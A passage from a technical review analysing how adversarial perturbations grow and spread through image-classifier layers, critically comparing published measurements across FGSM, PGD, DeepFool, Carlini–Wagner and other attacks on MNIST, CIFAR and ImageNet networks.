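A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so fooling one can't show where a deep network amplifies a perturbation. If small changes accumulate, the displacement should grow by a similar factor at every layer. If an attack works by switching particular units or creating interference between features, most of the growth could happen in one or two layers. These explanations also differ on how many directions an attack can use.

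### Growth from layer to layer

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies classifiers of network traffic rather than images, limits the growth at each layer of a ReLU network:

$$\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W^{(\ell)})\,\lVert\Delta_{\ell-1}\rVert_2.$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The biases cancel in the difference between two inputs, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only the weights can lengthen the displacement. In the small network with hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$, the spectral norms are 1.62 and 3.16, but the FGSM displacement grows by factors of only 1.43 and 1.48, because it doesn't point in the direction that each layer stretches most. The paper infers from spectral norms that growth is uneven across layers, but these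 are upper limits, so they allow uneven growth without showing that it happens. Like the growth factors, they also depend on the arbitrary scales of the hidden units.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth itself. They square the length of the displacement at stage $k$ of a network, divide by the number of units $n_k$, and compare consecutive stages:

$$d_k = \frac{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2^2}{n_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + 10^{-4}}.$$

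Stage 0 is the input and the last stage is the logits. The small constant keeps the ratio from becoming very large when $d_k$ is nearly zero. Growth at a transition counts as unusual if $A_k$ exceeds a limit of three standard deviations above its mean for randomly cropped, mirrored and noisy copies of clean images.

The experiments covered all 12 combinations of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). At least one transition exceeded its limit for 87.5 per cent of attacked images and 3.6 per cent of harmless copies. On average, an attacked image's largest $A_k$ made up 70 per cent of the sum of all its $A_k$.

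In this comparison, unusual growth appeared in 94 per cent of FGSM images, 99.9 per cent of PGD images, 76 per cent of Carlini–Wagner images and 80 per cent of AutoAttack images. The 70 per cent figure is an average over the four attacks, so the concentration may not hold for each of them. Yun and colleagues do not report this figure for the harmless copies, whose growth might be just as concentrated.

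Rescaling has little effect on the comparison with harmless copies, because multiplying a whole layer by a constant scales $A_k$ and its limit equally, apart from the effect of the small constant. But it can greatly change the 70 per cent figure. In the small network, the FGSM displacement has $A_0 \approx 2.1$ and $A_1 \approx 4.4$, so the step to the output accounts for 68 per cent of the total. If both hidden units are ten times larger, $A_0$ becomes about 205 and $A_1$ about 0.04, so the first step accounts for nearly all of it.

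Adding up the $A_k$ also exaggerates how uneven the growth is, because growth compounds. Suppose seven transitions each double $d_k$ and an eighth multiplies it by 20. The eighth accounts for 59 per cent of the sum, although the other seven together multiply $d_k$ by 128.

Mirroring also changes an image far more than an attack does. An $L_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 makes $d_0$ at most 0.001. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and mirrored pixels were unrelated, mirroring would make it 0.125. Such a large initial displacement has less room to grow, because it can hardly exceed the distance between unrelated images. Noise is a fairer comparison. Yun and colleagues built a detector from the largest $A_k$ and a second score, which measures how unstable the output is under small image transformations. The detector caught 96 per cent of attacks when they set its threshold using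 only crops, 98 per cent using only mirrored images and 80 per cent using only noise. Noise therefore resembles attacks more closely than the other copies do, though the detector can still tell most attacks from noise.

### Where the largest growth falls

The location of the largest $A_k$ varied with the dataset and the type of network. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the smaller network's value first.

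| Dataset | Networks | Attacked images with unusual growth (%) | Largest $A_k$ as share of sum (%) | Most common location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 97.5, 89.8 | 89.9, 75.8 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 95.8, 96.8 | 67.0, 62.7 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83.5, 84.1 | 59.8, 50.8 | third to fourth residual stage |
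| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82.3, 83.9 | 79.6, 77.6 | fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 84.6, 86.2 | 75.7, 71.4 | third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84.1, 81.6 | 53.2, 78.4 | input to first stage |

On CIFAR-10, the largest growth usually comes at the step to the logits, which has no ReLU, so region crossings can contribute only by shaping the displacement in earlier layers. Alignment between the displacement and the weights is enough to produce a sudden jump at this step. Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 units and every weight into a logit is 0.05 or −0.05. If each unit shifts by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the logit changes by 2.56 and $A_k$ is about 650. If the signs of the shifts are random, $A_k$ is typically about 1.3. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about the input pixels. Sudden growth is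 therefore evidence against steady accumulation but not against linearity, because a network can be linear along the whole path and still amplify a perturbation mostly in one layer.

The ImageNet ResNets fit the overlapping-features explanation somewhat better. Their displacement usually grows most between the third and fourth residual stages, where Gorton and Lewis also found the sharpest rise in active autoencoder units under PGD, though FGSM produced no such rise. The ImageNet VGG networks fit less well because their displacement grows most at the first stage, before interference could have built up over many layers. Yun and colleagues call the pattern an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

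### Directions around a single input

The number of adversarial directions around one input is different from the number of dimensions that the perturbations of many inputs span. For an affine two-class classifier, the shortest perturbations that reach the boundary are parallel for all inputs, so together they span one dimension. But around any single input, dozens of mutually perpendicular perturbations may cross the boundary if the budget is larger than that input's distance to the boundary.

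A lemma in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the exact number. Suppose each of $k$ perpendicular perturbations has length 1 and has to produce at least a share $\alpha$ of the change that a step of the same length along the gradient would produce. In $d$ dimensions, the largest possible $k$ is

$$k = \min\big\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor,\ d\big\}.$$

The squared shares of perpendicular directions along the gradient can't add up to more than 1. If the budget is five times the shortest distance to a flat boundary, a perturbation that uses the full budget reaches the boundary when a fraction $\alpha = 0.2$ of its length lies along the gradient. Up to $1/\alpha^2 = 25$ perpendicular perturbations can therefore reach the same boundary, all with an equal component along the gradient. So a large number of perpendicular perturbations in input space doesn't imply that the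 displacements inside the network point in equally many useful directions.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for perpendicular perturbations around 500 test images, using an ordinarily trained Inception v3 ImageNet classifier. It found more than 50 for 30 per cent of the images. The lemma applies to $L_2$ budgets and this search used $L_\infty$, but a nearly flat boundary could plausibly explain so many perturbations.

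Paiton and colleagues used a stricter search, looking for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. If the boundary between two classes were flat, this search would end after one direction, because any perturbation perpendicular to the first would run parallel to the boundary. An affine classifier with ten classes has nine independent differences between logits, so it allows at most nine directions. On CIFAR-10, the researchers stopped the search at 50 directions, which it reached for all 100 test images.

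Perturbations in the later directions weren't much longer than those in the first. The table gives the share of images for which a perturbation of a given $L_2$ length in the first, fifth or tenth direction fools an ordinarily trained network.

| Dataset | Length | First direction (%) | Fifth direction (%) | Tenth direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 |
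| MNIST | 2 | 98 | 15 | 5 |
| MNIST | 4 | 100 | 85 | 67 |

On CIFAR-10, finding 50 directions for every image is good evidence that the boundary bends towards the image in many directions. An imperfect search or the limits on pixel values could add a few directions beyond nine, but they are unlikely to add this many. The result is evidence against the network being exactly linear, but it could still be linear enough for one gradient step to succeed.

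The distances to the boundary in random directions between those the search found are weaker evidence that the boundary bends. They grew less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, but a flat boundary could produce that too. For an affine classifier, the distance in a typical random direction within an $m$-dimensional space that contains the gradient grows only as $\sqrt m$. Half of the directions would never reach a flat boundary, but the researchers excluded points with invalid pixel values, which could hide such cases.

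In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes is flat within each linear region and can bend only at region borders. Finding the boundary close to an image in many directions would therefore be evidence that region crossings shape it. Paiton and colleagues' curvature measurements are only indirect evidence about ReLU networks, because calculating curvature requires a smooth network and they used ELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more strongly in adversarial directions than in random ones.

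On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of the images, and a length that nearly always worked in the first direction rarely worked in the tenth. Paiton and colleagues think this happens because most pixels are already fully black or white, so their values can change only one way. They also found that clipping pixel values had undermined the earlier counts in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. When they repeated its method on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were exactly perpendicular after clipping.

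For data in a flat subspace, the account based on the data manifold predicts that the number of perpendicular adversarial directions at a fixed budget should grow in proportion to the number of dimensions outside the subspace, if the input size, the output and the share of active units stay fixed. This follows from the lemma above and the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which the squared length of the perpendicular gradient grows in the same proportion. The difference between CIFAR-10 and MNIST doesn't test this prediction, because the pixel limits affect the two datasets so differently. A test would have to vary the dimension of the data and keep everything else fixed.

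### Attacks confined to a random subspace

A related test restricts where an attack may move. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, chose a random subspace $V$ of the input space $X$ for each image and ran PGD inside it. For an $L_p$ budget with $p > 1$, they found that the success rate depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

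$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

For $L_\infty$, $q = 1$, so an attack that may change only 1 per cent of the coordinates needs about 100 times the perturbation budget to succeed as often as one that may change all of them. For $L_2$, $q = 2$ and the factor is 10. This scaling held for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it held somewhat less well for $L_1$.

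An affine classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ gives the same rule. The shortest perturbation inside $V$ that reaches the boundary has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w_V\rVert_q},$$

where $w_V$ is the part of $w$ that lies in $V$. If $V$ consists of randomly chosen coordinates, it contains on average a share $\dim V/\dim X$ of the sum $\sum_i |w_i|^q$. Taking the $q$-th root gives the exponent.

Godfrey and colleagues read the match as support for the linear account. A first-order estimate does predict how success changes with the budget and the dimension, even on ImageNet. But random subspaces average over directions, so the rule can't show whether a few directions matter more than others. Godfrey and colleagues also cite earlier theorems that give the same $L_2$ scaling for classifiers whose decision boundaries have limited curvature, so the rule is compatible with the bending that Paiton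 and colleagues measured.

### The low-rank Householder expansion

Instead of choosing a subspace at random, Johnson and Rim calculate one from the network's weights and the activations for a given image. Their method starts from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12\big(z + |z|\big),$$

where $|z|$ replaces every entry of $z$ by its absolute value. The vectors $z$ and $|z|$ have the same length, so a single reflection turns one into the other. A reflection of this kind, called a Householder reflection, has the form $I - 2vv^\top$, where the unit vector $v$ is perpendicular to the mirror. Here $v$ points along $z - |z|$, which is twice the negative part of $z$. Substituting the reflection for $|z|$ gives

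$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z.$$

For example, let $z = (3, -4, -3)$. Its negative part is $(0, -4, -3)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0, -0.8, -0.6)$. The product $v\cdot z$ is 5, and subtracting $5v$ from $z$ gives $(3, 0, 0)$, which is the ReLU's output. The activation pattern represents the same step as a diagonal matrix that removes two coordinates, while the Householder form removes only one direction, however many units are off.

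The next step is to make this substitution at every hidden layer. With three layers of weights and no biases, the network becomes

$$W_3(I - v_2v_2^\top)W_2(I - v_1v_1^\top)W_1x,$$

which multiplies out to four terms:

$$W_3W_2W_1x \;-\; W_3W_2v_1v_1^\top W_1x \;-\; W_3v_2v_2^\top W_2W_1x \;+\; W_3v_2v_2^\top W_2v_1v_1^\top W_1x.$$

The first term is the network with its ReLUs removed, and its matrix is the same for every input. Each of the other terms contains at least one factor $vv^\top$, so its matrix has rank one. These terms respond to the input only through $v_1^\top W_1x$ or $v_2^\top W_2W_1x$. With $L$ layers of weights there are $2^{L-1}$ terms, but all except the first depend on the input through at most $L-1$ directions:

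$$\psi_\ell = W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L-1.$$

To compute $\psi_\ell$, one passes the negative part that the ReLUs at layer $\ell$ removed back through the transposed weights, ignoring the ReLUs on the way. This requires no gradient. Johnson and Rim propose that adversarial perturbations lie largely in the subspace that these directions span.

The expansion gives the exact output at the image, but nearby it is less accurate than the affine map of the linear region. For example, if $z$ moves from $(3, -4, -3)$ to $(3, -3, -3)$, no unit switches and the ReLU output is still $(3, 0, 0)$, but the formula with $v$ held fixed gives $(3, 0.36, -0.48)$. Some error therefore appears even before the perturbation crosses a region border. Johnson and Rim limit their claims to small budgets because larger perturbations cross many of these borders.

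### Removing the identified directions

The test used a convolutional MNIST network with 99.48 per cent clean accuracy. Max-pooling first had to be rewritten with ReLUs as $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. The two pooling layers added four ReLU layers to the existing three, so each image has seven directions $\psi_\ell$ in a 784-dimensional input space.

Moving images along one of these directions at a time was a weak attack. With perturbations of up to 30 per cent of the image's length, it fooled the network on 7.79 per cent of images, compared with 1.88 per cent for random directions. AutoAttack fooled the network on 28.01 per cent of images with perturbations of only 10 per cent of the image's length.

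In their main test, Johnson and Rim removed from each AutoAttack perturbation the part that lay in its image's seven-dimensional subspace. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent. When they instead removed the part that lay in a random subspace of the same dimension, the rate fell only to 25.42 per cent, with little variation over five trials.

The seven directions matter far more than random ones, but the perturbations needn't lie mostly within them. Removing seven random dimensions out of 784 typically shortens a perturbation by less than half a per cent, yet it made about one in eleven successful attacks fail. Many of the adversarial inputs were therefore probably only just past the decision boundary, where removing a modest part of the perturbation would restore the correct class. The share of each perturbation's length inside the subspace would be more informative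 than the success rate.

A random subspace is also a weak baseline. In an affine network with ten classes, removing the nine directions that change the differences between logits would stop every attack, so the linear account also predicts a small set of important directions. Comparing the results with those from removing the gradients of the logits, or the seven directions computed for a different image, would show whether the Householder directions have a specific effect.

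Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and don't claim that their result carries over to larger images. Their perturbation budget corresponds to an $L_2$ length of about 0.92. In Paiton and colleagues' MNIST network, a perturbation of length 1 in the third direction fooled only about 3 per cent of images, so both results indicate that few directions are useful for an attack on MNIST at this size. On CIFAR-10, where at least 50 directions lead to a nearby boundary, removing seven might have much less effect.

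### Directions shared by many inputs

Johnson and Rim calculate a new subspace for each image, so seven dimensions per image could still add up to hundreds over a dataset. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the directions that images share. They scale the gradient at each input to length 1 and compute the covariance matrix of these gradient directions. Let $s_k$ be the sum of its $k$ largest eigenvalues. They prove that the subspace of the corresponding $k$ eigenvectors contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the gradient's length for all but at most

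$$\frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}$$

of the inputs, provided $\alpha < \sqrt{s_k}$. If $s_k = 0.8$, for instance, the subspace contains at least half of the gradient's length for at least 73 per cent of inputs. In a nearly affine classifier, an attack confined to that subspace would need at most twice the usual $L_2$ budget on those inputs. A random ten-dimensional subspace of MNIST's 784 dimensions would typically contain only 11 per cent of the gradient's length.

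In their experiments, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, both for two-layer ReLU networks with random hidden weights and for a convolutional network trained to separate zeros from eights on MNIST. They computed the top eigenvector from 1,000 inputs and applied it as a single perturbation to a separate test set. Its success rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget. The trained network had only two classes, which favours a single shared direction. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many more differences between logits that an attack can exploit.

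Shared directions are compatible with several of the accounts. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, and the construction of Melamed and colleagues perturbs every input in the data's subspace along one line. Networks with overlapping features could also have shared directions if the same overlaps affect many images. The accounts differ more on where a shared direction should point. It should be perpendicular to the data according to the theorem for flat data, but should carry information about the class according to the account from useful features. Dohmatob and colleagues measured how much the gradients had in common, but didn't compare the shared direction with the data manifold or train a new network on images perturbed along it.

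## Whether the difference depends on the attack algorithm

Two attacks can make a network give an image the same wrong label and still produce very different activations. The cause could be how each algorithm searches, but it could also be the size of the perturbation, the norm that limits it, or how far past the decision boundary the attack goes before it stops. Most published comparisons vary several of these factors at once.

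### How far six attacks move the last hidden layer

In the largest comparison, Armenta ran FGSM, PGD, APGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Square on six ImageNet networks, using 200 images for each attack on each network. FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

For four of the networks, Armenta gives the average length of the displacement at the last hidden layer as a multiple of how far shuffling the layer's units moves the same activations. Dividing each figure by the FGSM figure for the same network cancels that reference distance and any scale factor common to the whole layer.

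| Attack | ResNet-152 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| APGD | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DeepFool | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The differences are large. On VGG, PGD displaces the last hidden layer about 22 times as far as DeepFool does.

Perturbation size doesn't explain the gap between PGD and FGSM. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full 8/255, so a PGD perturbation with the same budget can't be much longer in any norm and is probably shorter. Yet PGD displaces the activations 2.4 to 4.4 times as far as FGSM does. Square also uses nearly the full budget on nearly every pixel, so its perturbations are about as long as FGSM's, but it displaces the activations less than FGSM does on all four networks.

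Square and DeepFool both stop soon after the class changes, but their perturbations differ greatly in size. Square's perturbation, a change of 8/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image, has an $L_2$ length of about 12. In DeepFool's original test on GoogLeNet, its perturbations were 0.19 per cent of the image's length, or roughly 0.4 for a mid-grey image. If DeepFool's perturbations were similar here, Square's were about 30 times as long, yet they moved the last hidden layer's activations only 1.4 to 2.8 times as far. At this layer, the stopping point seems to matter much more than the size of the perturbation.

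### The ordering by coherence

Armenta's main measure is coherence, the squared ratio of the logit change to the change in the knowledge matrix. The table lists the median coherence for each attack and network.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
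| Carlini–Wagner | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.453 | 0.191 |
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 1.28 | 0.837 |
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.338 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Armenta bases the main results on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, where no median exceeds 0.23. Armenta uses the other three networks only to check the ordering, and on two of them the PGD median is above 1. Some attacks on AlexNet and VGG were also weaker. For example, APGD ran for 10 steps instead of 50.

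The order is nearly the same everywhere. DeepFool, Square and Carlini–Wagner have the lowest coherence, FGSM comes next, and PGD and APGD have the highest. Kendall's $W$ measures this agreement. On each network, one ranks the six attacks from lowest coherence (1) to highest (6), then adds up each attack's ranks. Here the sums are 7 for DeepFool, 14 for Square, 15 for Carlini–Wagner, 24 for FGSM, 32 for APGD and 34 for PGD. $W$ is the sum of their squared distances from the mean of 21, divided by the largest value that sum could take:

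$$W = \frac{14^2 + 7^2 + 6^2 + 3^2 + 11^2 + 13^2}{630} = \frac{580}{630} \approx 0.921.$$

Identical rankings would give 1. In a million sets of random rankings, none reached 0.921.

A high $W$ shows only that the attacks rank similarly across networks. Armenta points out that ranking attacks by year of publication would also give perfect agreement, since the year is the same for every network.

Armenta repeated the comparison on the three main networks with different images and up to 1,000 pairs per attack. The attacks fell into the same groups ($W = 0.97$), but on ResNet-152 the confidence intervals didn't separate FGSM from the three attacks with lower coherence. The values were less stable than the order. On GoogLeNet, the median fell from 0.203 to about 0.065 for PGD and from 0.228 to about 0.071 for APGD.

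### Coherence and the distance past the boundary

Armenta interprets the ordering as reflecting how far each attack pushes the input past the decision boundary. One algorithm with different budgets can produce the same kind of ordering. In the small network with two hidden units, FGSM reaches the boundary with a budget of 0.28, where its coherence is 0.14. The coherence rises to 0.17 with a budget of 0.3 and to 0.24 with a budget of 0.35, although the search method and the final activation pattern are the same in all three cases.

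Ranking the attacks by logit change alone ($W = 0.975$) gives slightly better agreement across the six networks than ranking them by coherence. Ranking by the displacement at the last hidden layer gives $W = 0.971$. On four networks, coherence and logit change give the same order, so coherence adds nothing to the ranking there.

The change in the knowledge matrix varies much less between attacks than the change in the logits. The extreme case is ResNet-152, where DeepFool changed the matrix 96 per cent as much as PGD on average but moved the last hidden layer only a quarter as far. A few images could dominate these averages. If the averages are typical, this very deep network's slopes change so quickly around an image that a tiny perturbation alters them almost as much as a large one. On VGG, by contrast, DeepFool changed the matrix only 14 per cent as much as PGD.

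On the larger set of images, coherence ranks the attacks more consistently than logit change does ($W = 0.97$ against 0.82). Armenta therefore tested whether the attacks still differ after allowing for the logit change, by fitting a line for each network that predicts the logarithm of the matrix change from the logarithm of the logit change across the six attacks, then ranking the attacks by how far they lie above the line. The agreement between these rankings was 0.76 for all six networks, 0.89 for the four with the fuller attack settings, and 0.91 on the larger set. On four of the six networks, Square changed the matrix most for a given change in the logits.

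This is the study's clearest difference between attacks that remains after adjusting for the logit change, but perturbation size may still explain it. Square's perturbations are much longer than those of the other attacks that stop near the boundary, and a longer perturbation can change the slopes more for the same effect on the logits. The line is also based on only six points per network.

### Whether region crossings explain the ordering

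Armenta conjectures that iterative attacks with small steps have higher coherence because they cross fewer region borders and change the pixels to which the logits are most sensitive, while single-step and gradient-free attacks do the opposite. The conjecture doesn't fit the ordering well, because Carlini–Wagner also takes many small steps and DeepFool is iterative, yet both have low coherence.

The VGG test used between 134 and 141 successful attacks for each of APGD, DeepFool and Square. With the logit change held fixed, more crossings went with lower coherence for all three attacks. Without that control, only APGD showed this relationship. The rank correlation between pattern distance and coherence was −0.45 for APGD, 0.13 for Square and 0.44 for DeepFool. For DeepFool, median coherence was 0.02 in the third of images with the fewest switched units and 0.10 in the third with the most.

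The positive correlations arise because, under DeepFool and Square, images whose logits moved further also had more switched units (correlations of 0.72 and 0.68, respectively), and a larger logit change raises coherence. APGD showed no such correlation between logit change and switched units. With the logit change held fixed, pattern distance correlated with the matrix change at 0.34 to 0.38 for all three attacks. The evidence is best for APGD because its fixed $L_\infty$ budget keeps the $L_2$ length of its perturbations nearly constant, so differences in perturbation size are less likely to explain both the switches and the larger matrix change.

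All these correlations compare images under the same attack, so they can't explain differences between attacks. The conjecture holds only if PGD crosses fewer borders than FGSM, but the VGG test included neither attack.

### Differences from layer to layer

A comparison at the last hidden layer can miss differences that arise earlier. Steinberg and Munro examined the effects of three attacks at ten points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without the random start) and the $L_2$ version of Carlini–Wagner. FGSM and BIM both had a budget of 3/255. The three attacks succeeded on 83.2, 99.7 and 100 per cent, respectively, of the images that the network had classified correctly.

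The normalised displacement grew with depth for all three attacks, apart from a dip at the logits. Carlini–Wagner disturbed the intermediate layers least. The attacks differed mostly at the end of the network. BIM's displacement rose smoothly, FGSM's jumped between the logits and the softmax probabilities, and Carlini–Wagner's jumped between the probabilities and the final label.

Where the attack stops can explain the Carlini–Wagner jump. Suppose the network gives the clean image's class a probability near 1. An attack that stops at the boundary leaves two classes with probabilities near 0.5, so the probability vector moves by about $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. The label, written as a vector with a single 1, moves by $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, twice as far. BIM usually gives the wrong class a probability near 1, so the probability vector has already moved by about 1.41 and the distance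 barely grows at the last step.

The Carlini–Wagner images were so close to the decision boundary that rounding them to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file would essentially have undone the attack. Steinberg and Munro therefore left them unrounded, although they rounded the FGSM and BIM images.

Two attacks can move activations equally far but in different ways. *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compares how the activations are arranged. The graph for each layer and attack links every image in a batch to the images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity with its own. The similarity of two graphs is the cosine similarity between an image's links in one and its links in the other, averaged over the images. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change this similarity.

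They applied this to FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on a VGG16 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per batch. The graphs for different attacks were very similar in shallow layers but diverged in deeper layers, whether the attacks were untargeted or all aimed at the same class.

This divergence is weak evidence that the algorithms act differently. Every attack changes the shallow layers only slightly, so all the graphs there resemble the clean one. The changes grow with depth, so even two runs of the same algorithm could diverge in deeper layers, particularly with PGD, whose random starts lead to different end points. Running PGD twice on each image would have shown how much divergence to expect from one algorithm.

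Failed attacks also complicate the comparison. The untargeted attacks succeeded on only 41 to 56 per cent of images, and Chen and colleagues don't mention removing the rest. If PGD fools the network on an image and FGSM doesn't, the two perturbed copies will probably have different neighbours in deep layers simply because the network assigns them to different classes.

In the deep layers, the untargeted attacks resembled each other more than the targeted ones did, which surprised Chen and colleagues. They suggest that an untargeted attack mainly weakens the features of the original class, while a targeted attack must also add features of a new class, so targeted attacks can differ in more ways. Untargeted attacks on the same image may also be similar because they usually end in the same nearby class.

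*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) found more similarity between targeted attacks. It used five ImageNet networks (VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and eight classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana. BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner each perturbed 50 images of every class towards each of the other seven classes, which gave 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. A fourth attack pasted a ready-made "banana" patch onto the images.

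The cosine similarity between clean and adversarial activations fell with depth under every attack. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it came close to 0.2 for BIM and PGD. Mikriukov and colleagues then split the attacks' effects on deep activations into linear components, each a direction in activation space. A subset of these directions accounted for most of an attack's success. For a given target class, they were similar across attack algorithms and original image classes, though their strength varied with the algorithm.

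The algorithms seem to differ more in how far they move the activations than in the main directions they move them. Some of this agreement in direction is unavoidable near the output, because any attack that turns class $s$ into class $t$ must move the last hidden layer's activations partly along $w_t - w_s$, the difference between the two classes' output weights. Shared directions in early layers would be stronger evidence of similarity, but the components came from deep layers.

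### Recognising the attack from its image

If attack algorithms leave recognisable traces, a classifier should be able to identify which attack produced an image. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish clean images from those produced by each of five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner, $L_\infty$ Carlini–Wagner, and a patch attack that changes one small square of the image. They generated the attacked images using four different networks and, where the attack has a budget, set it to 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.

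| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Image and true perturbation | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Image and estimated perturbation | 94.2 | 85.5 |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64 images. Souri and colleagues estimated the perturbation by training a second network to reconstruct the clean image, then subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, the estimate worked as well as the true perturbation.

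The attacks do leave identifiable traces, but much of the classifier's accuracy could come from obvious properties of the perturbations. A clean image has no perturbation, a patch attack changes one square, PGD changes nearly every pixel by a limited amount, and DeepFool's changes are usually faint. A classifier could use these differences without learning anything about how the algorithms search. The hardest CIFAR-10 case was $L_\infty$ Carlini–Wagner, which the classifier identified 71.6 per cent of the time from the image and the true perturbation.

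Souri and colleagues tested whether the attacks also affect different parts of a network. For each attacked image, they calculated how strongly the loss depends on each convolutional filter's weights and compared this with the filter's usual value. They included only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, PGD, $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner and the patch attack gave the highest values in the last layers. DeepFool gave the highest values in earlier layers, and $L_\infty$ Carlini–Wagner gave high values in almost every layer.

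These values measure gradients with respect to the weights, not displacements, and their overall size depends on how confident the network is. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class. Its length is 0.71 when two classes tie at the boundary and 1.41 when the network is certain of the wrong class, so an attack that goes far past the boundary can double the values throughout the network.

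Of all the differences reported in these studies, the layer where the peak falls is perhaps the hardest to attribute to the norm or the stopping point. DeepFool and $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner use the same norm and both aim for small perturbations, yet the peak is in an early layer for one and a late layer for the other. However, Souri and colleagues fixed the weight $c$ in the Carlini–Wagner objective at 100 or 1,000 instead of searching for the smallest value that works, so its perturbations may have been larger than necessary and gone further past the decision boundary.

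### Folding between attacked digits

When Lewandowski and colleagues tested MNIST fives and sevens, the interaction coefficient (the difference between the folding of a path and the folding of its two parts) also depended on the attack. It was lowest under PGD when both digits were adversarial, but under FGSM it was about the same whether one digit was adversarial or both.

The experiment covers only two digits and small fully connected networks, and the paper shows the results only as points on a plot, without the attack budgets. The method averages only the nonzero coefficients from the parts of the path where they increase, and it isn't clear how much this selection matters. If the pattern is real, a difference in how the two attacks search could explain it, but so could how far they go past the boundary. PGD normally goes further than FGSM with the same budget, which could lower the coefficient.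 Stopping PGD when it reaches FGSM's loss would separate the two explanations.

### Failed attacks and unmatched settings

Failed attacks affect Armenta's comparison too. On AlexNet, the analysis includes all 200 pairs for FGSM and PGD but only 110 for each of the other attacks, because the logits didn't change for the rest. This is probably because those attacks leave an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it. The averages in the AlexNet column therefore cover different sets of images.

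On VGG, nearly all of the pairs stayed in the analysis, including 57 APGD pairs whose logits moved by less than 1. If the last hidden layer also hardly moved for those 57, removing them would raise APGD's displacement from 2.6 to about 3.7 times FGSM's, much closer to PGD's 4.4. Removing such pairs also raises APGD's median coherence from 0.84 to 1.09 and puts Carlini–Wagner below DeepFool, but the attacks still fall into the same broad groups.

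The order of the attacks also depends on which images remain. In the larger comparison, the DeepFool run on ResNet-152 stopped after 512 of 1,000 images. Armenta restricted every attack on that network to those 512 because using all the images available for each attack would have reversed the order of Carlini–Wagner and FGSM.

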